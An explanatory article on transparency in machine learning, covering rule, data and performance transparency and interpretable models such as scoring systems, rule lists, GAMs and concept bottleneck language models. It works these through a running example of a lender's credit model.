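# Transparency in machine learning: interpretable models, datasheets and model cards

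## What does it mean for a machine-learning model to be transparent?

A machine-learning model is transparent to a person when they can get the information they need to understand, check or challenge it. Such a model is a computer program that makes predictions using a rule that an algorithm derived from examples, rather than a rule a programmer wrote by hand, as in older software. Lenders use these models to approve loans, employers to filter job applicants, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The people affected often cannot find out how the model reached its result, what data its developers used, or how often it is wrong. Developers have tried to supply that information by choosing models simple enough to read and by publishing standard documents, chiefly the datasheet, which describes a dataset, and the model card, which reports a trained model's test results and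 limits.

Transparency has no settled meaning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed research on the closely related idea of interpretability and found that researchers seldom defined it and wanted it for different and sometimes conflicting reasons. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that transparency can also mean either a property of the system or what a person is in a position to know. The definition above depends on the person, so a formula that is transparent to a statistician may be opaque to a loan applicant.

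### A lender's model

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. It has records of 50,000 past loans. Each record contains facts about the borrower at the time of the application, called features, and the outcome (repaid or defaulted), called the label. The lender uses three features: the debt ratio (the share of available credit the borrower is using), the number of late payments in the past two years, and the average age of the borrower's accounts in years.

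The lender sets 10,000 records aside as test data. It gives the other 40,000, the training data, to a learning algorithm, which searches for the numbers that make the predictions fit the labels best. Those numbers are the model's weights. The result is a formula:

score = 4 − 3 × debt ratio − 0.8 × late payments + 0.1 × average account age

A standard function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into a probability of repayment, and the lender approves anyone at 90% or above. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5, two late payments and accounts that are six years old on average has a score of 1.5 and a repayment probability of 82%, so the lender refuses her. Statisticians call this model a logistic regression. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses the same technique for its credit models and, as Lipton notes, gives interpretability as a reason.

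A model can fit its training data closely and still do badly on new cases, so the lender now runs it on the 10,000 test records. The error rate is the share of records it gets wrong. Suppose the model would have refused 600 people who repaid and approved 200 who defaulted. That makes 800 errors, or an error rate of 8%. But the lender knows the outcome only for people to whom it lent money, so the test records leave out everyone it turned away, and the error rate among all applicants could be quite different.

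### Rule, data and performance

Rule transparency is information about how the model computes its output. Data transparency covers the data the developers used to build it, and performance transparency covers how well it works and for whom.

The refused applicant can use the formula to calculate that one late payment instead of two would have put her at 91% and secured the loan. She can also calculate that doubling her credit limit, with no change in her spending, would halve her debt ratio, which would be just enough for her to qualify. Lipton describes the same weakness in real credit scores, which borrowers can raise by asking for larger credit lines without becoming any better able to repay. Publishing a rule therefore lets people game it, which may make its predictions worse.

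The formula contains no error rate. Suppose 8,000 of the test records belong to people aged 25 or over and 2,000 to younger people, and the model gets 480 of the older group wrong and 320 of the younger. The error rates are then 6% and 16%, but the overall rate of 8% does not show the difference. Although age does not appear in the formula, a careful reader might suspect that the age of a person's accounts stands in for it. The size of the gap can be found only from test results broken down by group, which researchers call a disaggregated evaluation.

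| | The applicant can learn | A bank thinking of buying the model can learn | A regulator can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | which facts counted against her, and what would have changed the result | whether the rule fits the bank's own lending policy and the features it collects | whether the rule uses a feature that the law forbids |
| Data | whether the records include people in her situation | whether past borrowers resemble the bank's customers | how the lender collected the records, and whom they leave out |
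| Performance | how often the model wrongly refuses people like her | what losses to expect, if its customers resemble the test cases | whether error rates differ between groups that the law protects |

### When can a person follow the rule?

The lender's formula is an easy case. For harder ones, Lipton separates three senses in which a model's workings can be transparent.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. Anyone with a pocket calculator can do this for the lender's three-feature formula. If the same type of formula had 5,000 features, scoring one applicant would take about 14 hours at ten seconds per multiplication, and no one could hold the whole formula in mind.

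A decision tree, which asks a chain of yes-or-no questions about each applicant until it reaches a decision, fails in a different way. A tree grown from 40,000 loans may have thousands of end points, but the path for any single applicant runs through perhaps 30 questions, so a person can easily follow one prediction without being able to follow the whole model. Lipton accepts that simulatability may therefore divide into two types, one depending on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. The philosopher Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects to calling a whole model transparent because one path through it can be followed. A program too tangled to understand can still have short paths, such as one that ends at once in an error message, and a person who follows one learns almost nothing about the rest. Her objection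 is persuasive for a regulator, who has to judge how the lender treats everyone, but a refused applicant may need only the 30 questions that led to her own refusal.

Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. The 5,000-feature formula can be decomposable even though nobody can simulate it, because a person can look up the weight on a late payment to see how it affects the result. But this holds only if the features are meaningful. Engineers often improve a linear model by feeding it elaborate combinations of the raw facts, and a weight on such a combination explains little. Even the weight on a simple feature can mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

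Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns the learning algorithm. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, whether the model has three features or 5,000. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks, which pass inputs through many layers of simple connected units. Use of these terms still varies. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's three headings and limits the depth of its decision trees so that they stay simulatable, but it uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean the openness of the mathematics between input and output.

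Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a very deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules. He leaves open how long a "reasonable" time is. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, treat that as a matter for experiment. They argue that researchers should judge a model by what people can do with it, and that a regulator asking why a lender refused someone a loan may need something different from an engineer looking for a bug.

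### The algorithm, the code and the run

A person can know a lender's formula exactly and still be wrong about what the lender's computer did. Creel therefore distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency means knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

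For the lender, functional transparency means knowing the formula and the 90% threshold. The code might still read a blank debt ratio as zero, which would raise the score of everyone with a missing entry. Even if the code is correct, the credit bureau's file might arrive with two columns swapped. Creel's own examples come from science. Cosmologists who ran the same calculation through two standard software packages found coding errors that their field had not noticed. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays flip bits in the hardware and corrupt the data, which nobody could detect by reading the program.

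Creel argues that each kind of transparency can occur without the others. For example, with the weights and an input, a patient person could trace the response of every unit in a small neural network and predict its output, but still not know why the network classified the case as it did or how much each unit contributed. Creel also considers the scores that courts use to predict reoffending. If police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, a score that relies on arrest records will carry that bias, and inspecting the algorithm or the code will not reveal it. Someone has to know how the police and courts gathered the records. Creel classifies this knowledge as part of run transparency, though it is mostly about data.

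Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, names three sources of opacity: companies and states keep their methods secret, most people lack the technical knowledge to read them, and machine-learning algorithms operate in a way and at a scale that resist understanding. Burrell analyzes only the third, which troubles even skilled builders and users, but a loan applicant can face all three. If a lender scores applicants with a secret three-feature formula, it can end the secrecy by publishing the formula, and applicants who cannot read it will need a plain letter or an adviser. If the lender uses a neural network with a million weights, publication and education together will not be enough. People use "black box" for both secret models and complex ones, so even the three-feature formula is a black box to anyone from whom the lender withholds it.

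### Interpretable models, explanations and documents

Suppose the lender switches to a large neural network, and the refused applicant asks for reasons. The lender can apply LIME, a widely used explanation method. It varies the details of her application, records how the network's output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. The lender then cites two late payments and a high debt ratio as the reasons. This is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces after training.

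The list does not describe the calculation that led to her refusal. Creel points out that LIME draws its reasons from a small linear model that the original system never builds. Creel still counts the method as a gain, because it picks out features that did matter near that one case and can reveal strange correlations. Lipton is warier, because a developer who tunes explanations until people find them satisfying may end up with plausible but misleading ones. He compares this to university admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

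When a model is interpretable, an applicant can read the formula that produced her score and does not have to trust a second model's explanation of it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for this reason that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes explained by a second model.

Documentation serves a different purpose. A lender could write a model card for either the formula or the neural network. A card that reports a 16% error rate for people under 25 does not explain why the applicant was refused. But that error rate may give her grounds to contest the decision, and she could not learn it from the formula or LIME's list. Confusion arises when a company offers one kind of transparency to someone who asked for another, such as a long technical report to a person who wants to know why she did not get a loan.

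### Open weights and open code

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often publish their models' weights and call the result open. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, a full description of the architecture, the tokenizer that splits text into units, and enough code to run the model on any input. With a closed model, a user sends text to a hidden procedure and gets text back. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most publicly released models are open-weight but not open source, because their developers withhold the training code and datasets.

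Because the lender's model is simple, publishing its four numbers and the names of its three features would reveal the whole rule. For a network with billions of weights, publication only allows the kind of tracing that Creel found uninformative. The weights also do not come with a list of the training data. They do help people assess performance, since anyone who has them can run tests, which is an advantage over a closed model. But the tester still needs cases with known outcomes, and needs to know that those cases were not in the training data. A bank that bought the lender's model but had no loan records could not calculate its error rates.

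The lender's training code alone would leave out even more, because it would show the training procedure but not the records used or the resulting weights. In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish openness, which concerns the licence on each component, from completeness, which concerns how many of the components a developer releases. They found that most developers release only the architecture and the final weights.

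In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the official documents of 41 language-model entries against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, the main stage of training on large collections of text. The 27 open-weight entries met 5.19 criteria on average, and the best of them met 10. Documents for most of these entries gave the size of the training data, but none gave its composition by subject area or access to the training code. The 14 entries whose developers had released substantial code and data resources met 16.07 criteria on average. Part of that difference arises because access to code and data counted toward both the grouping and the score. None of the 41 entries had adequate documentation of how far the training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate the models.

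Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* calls a model open if its weights are public, and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. Companies that release weights differ widely in how much they disclose, so releasing weights does not require secrecy about data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. Among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the overall mean of about 41.

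### From transparency to accountability

People often ask for transparency because they want someone to answer for a model's effects. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens developed the definition for the institutions of the European Union, but it fits a lender equally well.

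For Bovens, accountability differs from merely providing information because it carries the possibility of consequences. These consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity that ends a career, and they may come from a different body than the one that uncovers the failure. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to apply the pressure. By this standard, a lender that posts its formula, data sources and test results on a website is transparent but not yet accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine the material and the lender need not reply to anyone who does. A regulator that can demand records, question the lender's managers and fine the company is a forum in the full sense. The applicant on her own is not, though she may be able to take the lender to one, such as a court.

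Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, attack the reasoning they find behind many calls for transparency, that observing a system produces knowledge of it and that this knowledge produces the power to govern it. They describe ten ways this reasoning can fail. An organisation may release so much material that nobody finds the part that matters. Data brokers have kept trading personal information despite demands for openness, because exposure does little to a business that is not vulnerable to shame. Disclosure also puts the burden on individuals, who must find the information, interpret it and have some means of acting on it. Full access does not guarantee understanding either. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access to the system could not say precisely where the fault lay.

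Systems also change over time, while source code, training data and test data describe a system at one moment. The lender may publish a formula in January, then retrain its model in June, raise the threshold from 90% to 95% in July, or let branch staff overrule the result. The published formula will cover none of this. Ananny and Crawford therefore want scrutiny to cover the whole system of people, institutions, data and code, whereas calls to open the black box focus on one component.

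They argue from examples and theory, and do not measure how often disclosure fails. Their argument also allows for a good deal of disclosure, since they accept that holding a system to account may require access to its code. They add to Bovens's account a doubt about the forum, which may have every formal power and still not understand what the actor discloses. A regulator that can fine the lender, and has read its formula, will miss the 16% error rate among younger applicants unless it also obtains the test results by age. A consumer group that finds the figure first can publicise it, but cannot order the lender to change the model.

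## How do interpretable models work, and how accurate are they?

The lender's logistic regression is one of the oldest kinds of interpretable model. Among the others, scoring systems add up points, rule lists and sparse decision trees check a few conditions, and generalized additive models add up curves. Concept bottleneck models place a layer of named concepts inside a neural network, so a person can follow only part of the model's computation.

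### Scoring systems

A scoring system gives an applicant a small whole number of points for each of a few facts, adds the points up and compares the total with a threshold. The lender's version could fit on an index card:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| At least one late payment in the past two years | +2 |
| More than 80% of available credit in use | +2 |
| Income verified | −1 |
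| Accounts older than five years on average | −1 |

The lender refuses anyone who scores 3 or more. Suppose a man has one late payment, 90% of his credit in use, a verified income and accounts that average three years old. He scores 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so the lender refuses him. If his accounts averaged six years old, he would score 2 and get the loan.

Adding up the points is the whole computation. Each of the four facts is either true or false, so there are only 16 possible kinds of applicant, and a reader can check them all. Only three of the 16 are refused, and one rule covers them: applicants with a late payment and more than 80% of their credit in use are refused unless they have both a verified income and older accounts.

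Anyone who works this out may also notice that the lender always approves an applicant with ten late payments who uses 79% of her credit, because she scores at most 2. A loan officer who thinks this is reckless can fix it by changing a point value, though experiments are needed to show whether people do notice such things. The card would also approve the woman whom the logistic regression rejected. Her two late payments add 2 points, her debt ratio of 0.5 adds none, and her six-year-old accounts subtract 1, so she scores at most 1.

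Committees of experts have often chosen such points by hand, especially in medicine. A learning algorithm can also derive them from data. The obvious method is to round the weights of a logistic regression, but this can make the score less accurate. The lender's weights of −3, −0.8 and 0.1 would become −3, −1 and 0, and the age of the applicant's accounts would no longer affect the score. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2019) instead search among whole-number scores for one that fits the data well and uses few facts. With 20 candidate facts and points from −5 to 5, there are more than 600 billion billion possible cards, so their software has to prove that large groups of cards cannot contain the best one, without trying each card.

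### Rule lists and optimal sparse trees

A rule list is a chain of conditions, and the first one that fits a case decides it. The best-known example comes from criminal justice. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, presented an algorithm called CORELS. They ran it on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. CORELS produced this list for predicting a new arrest within two years:

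1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These three conditions gave the right answer in about two thirds of cases, roughly the same as COMPAS, whose vendor kept its formula secret. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) reports that COMPAS was 65% accurate on the Broward County data. The comparison became famous because the secret formula seemed no more accurate than the rule list. The list is still not a good predictor, since it is wrong about one person in three. The accuracy figures are also based on arrests, so Creel's point about biased policing applies to the list as much as to COMPAS.

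CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training records it gets wrong + penalty × number of rules

The algorithm builds lists from the top down. Later rules apply only to cases that earlier rules haven't decided, so they can't correct the earlier rules' mistakes. Adding rules can only add to the penalty. So if the mistakes and penalty of an unfinished list already total more than those of the best complete list so far, the algorithm can discard every list that begins the same way. Once it has checked or discarded every possible list, it has proved that none is better than the best one it found. The proof holds only for the training data, the penalty and the candidate conditions that the developer chose.

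Optimal sparse trees apply the same idea to decision trees. The end points of a tree are its leaves, and the algorithm minimises

share of training records it gets wrong + penalty × number of leaves

Suppose the lender sets the penalty at 0.001. A tree with 8 leaves that gets 8.5% of the training records wrong has a total of 0.085 + 0.008 = 0.093. A tree with 30 leaves that gets 7.5% wrong has a total of 0.105, so the algorithm chooses the smaller tree. With 40,000 training records, an extra leaf has to correct more than 40 of them to lower the total. The penalty keeps the tree readable and stops the algorithm from adding leaves to fit chance patterns in the training data.

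Ordinary tree algorithms are greedy. They pick the question that best separates the cases at the current step and never revisit it. A first question that separates the cases well may then require many more questions later. GOSDT, the leading optimal method, considers whole trees and uses bounds like those in CORELS to skip most of them. In the tests reported in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, GOSDT produced much smaller trees than the greedy method and predicted almost as well, but took about 100 times as long to train. Recent versions speed up the search by using a black-box model to guide it. The finished tree does not need the black-box model, so it remains interpretable.

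### Generalized additive models

Scoring systems and trees cut every feature at a threshold. On the lender's card, an applicant who uses 79% of her credit gets no points and one who uses 81% gets two. A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces the threshold with a curve. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, trace the method to Hastie and Tibshirani in 1986 and give its formula:

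F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the value of one feature, such as the debt ratio, and f₁ is a curve that converts this value into a contribution to the total. The constant f₀ is a starting point that is the same for everyone. The lender's logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

To score an applicant, a person reads one number off each curve and adds them to a constant. Suppose the constant is 2.4, and the curves give −0.2 for a debt ratio of 0.5, −0.9 for two late payments and +0.3 for six-year-old accounts. The total is 1.6, which the lender's standard function converts into a repayment probability of 83%. The debt-ratio curve might be nearly flat up to 0.3 and fall steeply after 0.8, a shape that a single weight could not express.

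A plain GAM cannot represent features that matter in combination. Perhaps late payments are a much worse sign when someone's accounts are new. Lou and colleagues dealt with this in 2013 by adding terms for pairs of features:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The symbol Σ means a sum, first over single features and then over pairs. A person can still read a pair term because it fits on a chart with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution. But 20 features form 190 pairs, so the algorithm has to choose a few that matter.

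The Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, is now the standard way to fit such a model. It starts with every curve flat at zero. For each feature in turn, it fits a very small tree to the remaining errors, using only that feature, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the feature's curve. Many rounds of this may produce thousands of trees, but every tree that uses the debt ratio uses nothing else, so they add up to a single curve, which the lender can store as a table.

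An EBM also differs in this way from gradient-boosted trees, the black-box method that has long dominated prediction on tables of data. XGBoost and CatBoost, two popular versions, also add up many small trees that correct each other's errors, but their trees mix several features, so the sum does not separate into curves that a person could inspect.

Curves are harder to interpret when two features are correlated, such as income and credit limit, because the algorithm can divide their joint effect between the two curves in different ways. Each curve then depends on which other features are in the model, as with the vaccination weight in Lipton's flu example. The curves still show exactly what the model does, and researchers reading one in a model of pneumonia risk found a pattern that could have endangered patients.

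### Concept bottleneck models

Points, rules and curves all need features that mean something. The columns of a loan file do, but a single pixel of an X-ray does not, and neither does one entry in a long list of bank transactions. Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020 for data of this sort. It works in two steps:

raw input → concepts → prediction

Suppose the lender starts using applicants' bank transactions. A neural network takes the transactions and estimates a few concepts, such as "receives a regular salary", "often overdrawn" and "pays rent on time", each as a number between 0 and 1. A short linear formula then calculates the probability of repayment from those numbers alone. The lender has to train the network on examples that people have labelled with the outcome and each concept. The training procedure penalises errors in predicting both the concepts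 and the outcome.

A loan officer can check the network's concept scores against the bank statement. If the network gives a self-employed plumber 0.1 for regular salary because his clients pay on different days, the officer can change the score to 1 and recalculate. She can follow exactly how the model calculates the result from these scores but not how the network arrived at 0.1, so the model is interpretable only from the concepts onward.

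Concepts may also carry more information than their names suggest. If a concept's value varies slightly with some other fact that helps the prediction, training will tend to preserve that variation. Researchers call this leakage. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The calculation from concept to prediction would still be exact, but a reader who trusted the concept's name would misunderstand it.

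Strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy, according to Gao and colleagues, because they discard useful information that no concept covers. One remedy is a side channel, which lets some unnamed information reach the prediction along with the concepts. Another is to represent each concept with a long list of numbers instead of one, so that it can carry more nuance. Gao and colleagues count models with side channels as interpretable by design because changing a concept changes the output, but they accept that the concepts then explain only part of the prediction. Anyone who relies on such a model needs to know how much the prediction depends on the unnamed information.

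### Why a simple accurate model often exists

The lender's logistic regression made 800 errors on 10,000 test records. Suppose the points card makes 830. The two models are almost equally accurate, but they work differently and give different predictions for the woman with two late payments. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this situation the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set is all the models in some broad class whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. If the best possible model makes 800 errors and the margin is half a percentage point, the set includes every model in the class that makes 850 errors or fewer.

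If the Rashomon set is large, it probably contains a simple model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) develop this argument in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, and a rough calculation illustrates it. Suppose a flexible class of models includes 10,000 that are simple enough to read, scattered through the class at random. If one in every 1,000 models in the class belonged to the Rashomon set, the chance that none of the simple models did would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If only one in a million belonged, that chance would be 99%.

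Because simple models are not scattered at random, the formal version of the argument assumes that every good complicated model has a simple one close to it. This is plausible for many tables of data but has to be checked. Researchers also can't list all the models in a flexible class, so they rely on indirect signs, such as very different algorithms reaching about the same accuracy on the same data.

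Noise also helps simple models match complicated ones. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on illness, divorce and job loss, none of which appears in the lender's records. A complicated model cannot predict these events any better than a simple one, so many models end up with nearly the same error rate. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. It applies to lending, criminal justice and much of medicine, but less to recognising a face in a photograph, where the answer is almost always in the data and the difficulty is extracting it.

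When the Rashomon set is large, who gets a loan may depend on an arbitrary choice between equally good models. The logistic regression and the points card could disagree about as few as 30 of the 10,000 test applicants, or as many as 1,630 if they never made the same mistake. The reasons for a decision can also change with the model. Madsen and colleagues cite work by Brunet and colleagues, who found that models of nearly equal accuracy can give opposite explanations, with the same feature counting for a person in one and against them in another. An applicant can see from a readable rule that this lender refused her because of her late payments, but that doesn't mean late payments cause people to default.

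### How accurate are they on tables of data?

According to the Rashomon set argument, a simple, accurate model is likely to exist, but only tests can show whether developers find one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, published in January 2026, tested 12 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. It used nine methods to predict a number, such as a price, in 137 of the datasets, and seven to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a borrower will default, in the other 79. Four methods were used for both tasks.

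EBMs did best both at predicting numbers and at answering yes-or-no questions. For predicting numbers, the other methods ranked in a clear order behind them. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short algebraic formula, came close, with no significant difference from EBMs in a direct comparison of scores. Plain linear models were near the bottom. For yes-or-no questions, the EBM's lead was slight and most of the other methods overlapped, apart from naive Bayes, a simple probability method that did badly. The researchers tried to predict which method would win from a dataset's size, balance and other properties, but mostly failed for yes-or-no questions. A lender therefore has to try several methods on its own records. The overlap is also to be expected if many of these datasets have large Rashomon sets.

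The researchers also changed the mix of outcomes between training and testing, much as a recession would change the share of borrowers who default. On numerical tasks, EBMs and symbolic regression stayed near the top, while decision trees and polynomial formulas dropped in the ranking. The benchmark included no black-box models, so it cannot show how much accuracy interpretable models give up by comparison.

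In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) tested two simple models, logistic regression and a decision tree, against XGBoost on seven public datasets. They scored the models by macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses and gives every class equal weight. For each dataset, the table shows the better of the two simple models' scores.

| Dataset | Better simple model | XGBoost | Gap |
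|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| Income above a threshold | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spam email | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Car ratings | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| Forest type | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| Phases of a hand gesture | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

The gap on credit risk is too small to mean much, because that dataset has only 1,000 records and the standard deviation of scores between repeated runs in these experiments was as high as 0.032. The gap is large on the gesture data, which consists of measurements of moving hands. Any one of these measurements is uninformative until a model combines it with others. This pattern fits the argument about noise, since the gap is small where the outcome depends on events outside the data and large where the data contains the answer but spreads it across many measurements.

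Elhadri and colleagues did not include an EBM, which would probably have narrowed some of these gaps. They tested their own model, which starts as a neural network. A second component breaks the network's internal signals into features, and a rule-finding program describes each feature in words, such as "unmarried, under 37 and without much schooling". The prediction is a weighted sum of these features. The model came within 0.004 of XGBoost on the gesture data and within 0.016 on credit risk.

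Calling the model fully interpretable is generous. A credit decision involves 19 active features on average, each with its own rule, and a forest prediction involves 115. The rules are also approximate. On the income data, some rules covered about three quarters of the cases that strongly activated a feature, while one covered only 24%. The model's prediction is an exact sum over its features, but the names given to those features are a kind of post-hoc explanation.

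### Tabular foundation models

Black-box benchmarks for interpretable models now include tabular foundation models as well as boosted trees. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on many datasets, often artificial ones. Given a table of past cases with known outcomes, it predicts the outcome of a new case without further training. These models now often outperform boosted trees and are at least as opaque.

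Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, use such a model to construct a simple formula for each new case. For the lender, the method would work like this:

1. The foundation model predicts the outcome for every past borrower, without seeing that borrower's own result.
2. An algorithm fits one linear formula to all of these predictions. This captures the broad effect of each feature.
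3. When a new applicant arrives, the foundation model picks out past borrowers whom it represents as similar to her.
4. The algorithm fits a second linear formula to the errors that the first one makes on those borrowers.
5. The two formulas add up to a single linear formula, which scores the applicant.

In 386 tests, this method was 1.1 percentage points behind TabICLv2, the foundation model that guided it. The method beat CatBoost in 266 of those tests. If the lender lost 1.1 points of accuracy on its 10,000 test records, it would make 110 more errors. Eisenberg and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the linear score can differ from the foundation model's prediction. The limit is tighter when the borrowers in the neighbourhood resemble the applicant more closely.

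The applicant can read the formula that decided her case, which LIME could not give her. But the formula does not show why the foundation model chose those particular borrowers as her neighbours, as Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge. Each applicant also gets a different formula, so a regulator who wants to know how the lender treats everyone has no single rule to inspect and would have to study thousands of formulas and the black box that shaped them.

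*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) makes a different part of the computation readable by replacing the last stage of a foundation model with a weighted average of past outcomes. If the weight is split equally among ten past borrowers and seven repaid, the predicted probability of repayment is 70%. The lender can show the applicant the ten cases behind her prediction. The method can also report how many past cases effectively contributed to a prediction, which is useful because an average over ten people is much easier to check than one over 10,000. On 55 datasets it was about as accurate as existing foundation models. As with the linear method, a network that nobody can follow determines which cases count as similar.

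On ordinary tables of data, models with an interpretable final step are now at most about one percentage point less accurate than the best black boxes. A model readable from beginning to end can be nearly as accurate on noisy data such as credit records, but it may be much less accurate on sensor data.

### Language models

Interpretable models are harder to build for text than for tables. A language model produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using billions of weights that mean nothing to a reader individually. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, have taken the concept bottleneck further for text than anyone before them. In August 2026 they described Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (the weights and other numbers set during training).

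The researchers first needed a list of concepts, and no suitable one existed, so they had a language model tag 44 million short passages of text. They grouped the roughly 500 million resulting tags into more than 33,000 named concepts, covering subjects such as medicine and law as well as style, such as tone. A smaller model then labelled each of the roughly 11 billion passages in the training text with the concepts that appear in it.

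To check that the names meant something, researchers showed people the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts, without the concept's name. People found a recognisable idea in the words in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. When people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, they gave the automatic names an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. Most of the automatic names are therefore reasonable, but some may not be.

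An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and a final layer uses this list to give every possible next token a score. Steerling-8B has an extra module between these two stages. The module rebuilds the hidden state h as a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + e

The part k comes from the named concepts. Each concept has a fixed list of numbers. The module multiplies each list by the concept's strength in the current text, from 0 to 1, and adds the results together. The part u works the same way but uses unnamed concepts that the model developed during training, about three times as many as the named ones. The remainder e is whatever the concepts do not capture.

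Because the final layer only multiplies and adds, the score of a token y splits into the same three parts:

score of y = k · w + u · w + e · w

Here w is the final layer's list of weights for that token, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose the token "loan" gets a score of 4.9. The named concepts might supply 2.5 of this (2.1 from "personal finance" and 0.4 from "formal letters"), the unnamed concepts 1.8, and the remainder 0.6. These figures involve no estimation, unlike those of a post-hoc explanation. To keep the list of concepts short enough to read, the finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time.

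People can also use the named concepts to control the model. Madsen and colleagues tested this by strengthening a concept and checking whether the text changed to match. In an early version, about a third of the concepts they tried had no effect, however much they were strengthened. After the model was trained specifically for this, language models acting as judges scored the presence of the intended concept at 1.25 out of 2 on average, and the quality of the writing at 1.06. Strengthening a concept can therefore change the output, but it still tends to make the writing worse.

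#### What it costs

On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of about 58%. Madsen and colleagues point out that these models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the concept module does not account for all of the six-point gap. The gap was larger among versions tuned to follow instructions, where Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six tests and five comparable models averaged about 45%. All of these models are far weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026.

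A fairer comparison holds everything else constant. Madsen and colleagues trained a range of smaller models on the same data, with and without the module. They found that the module made the models perform slightly worse, and that this gap did not grow as they used more computing power. This is encouraging, but the trend may look better than it is because the list of concepts stayed the same size throughout. The module therefore made up about 89% of the smallest models and only 4% of Steerling-8B. They acknowledge that this held back the smallest models and made the improvement with size look steeper. They also tried removing the remainder e, which would have forced every prediction through the concepts, but they kept it because the model became much less capable without it.

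#### How much stays unnamed

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the model's output scores, and for 89.3% after instruction tuning, which leaves a remainder of about 11 to 12%. These figures include unnamed concepts, so they don't show how much the named ones contribute. In the "loan" example, named and unnamed concepts together supply 4.3 of the 4.9 points, or 88%. The share would be the same if named concepts contributed 0.5 points and unnamed ones 3.8, but a reader would then learn very little.

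Everything before the module is also unnamed. The 96% of the parameters that lie outside the module include the whole network that determines how strongly each concept applies, and that network is as hard for a person to follow as any other of its size. Madsen and colleagues promise only an exact account of how concepts lead to words, which is a real advance on post-hoc explanations. But that account doesn't explain why the model treated a letter as being about personal finance in the first place.

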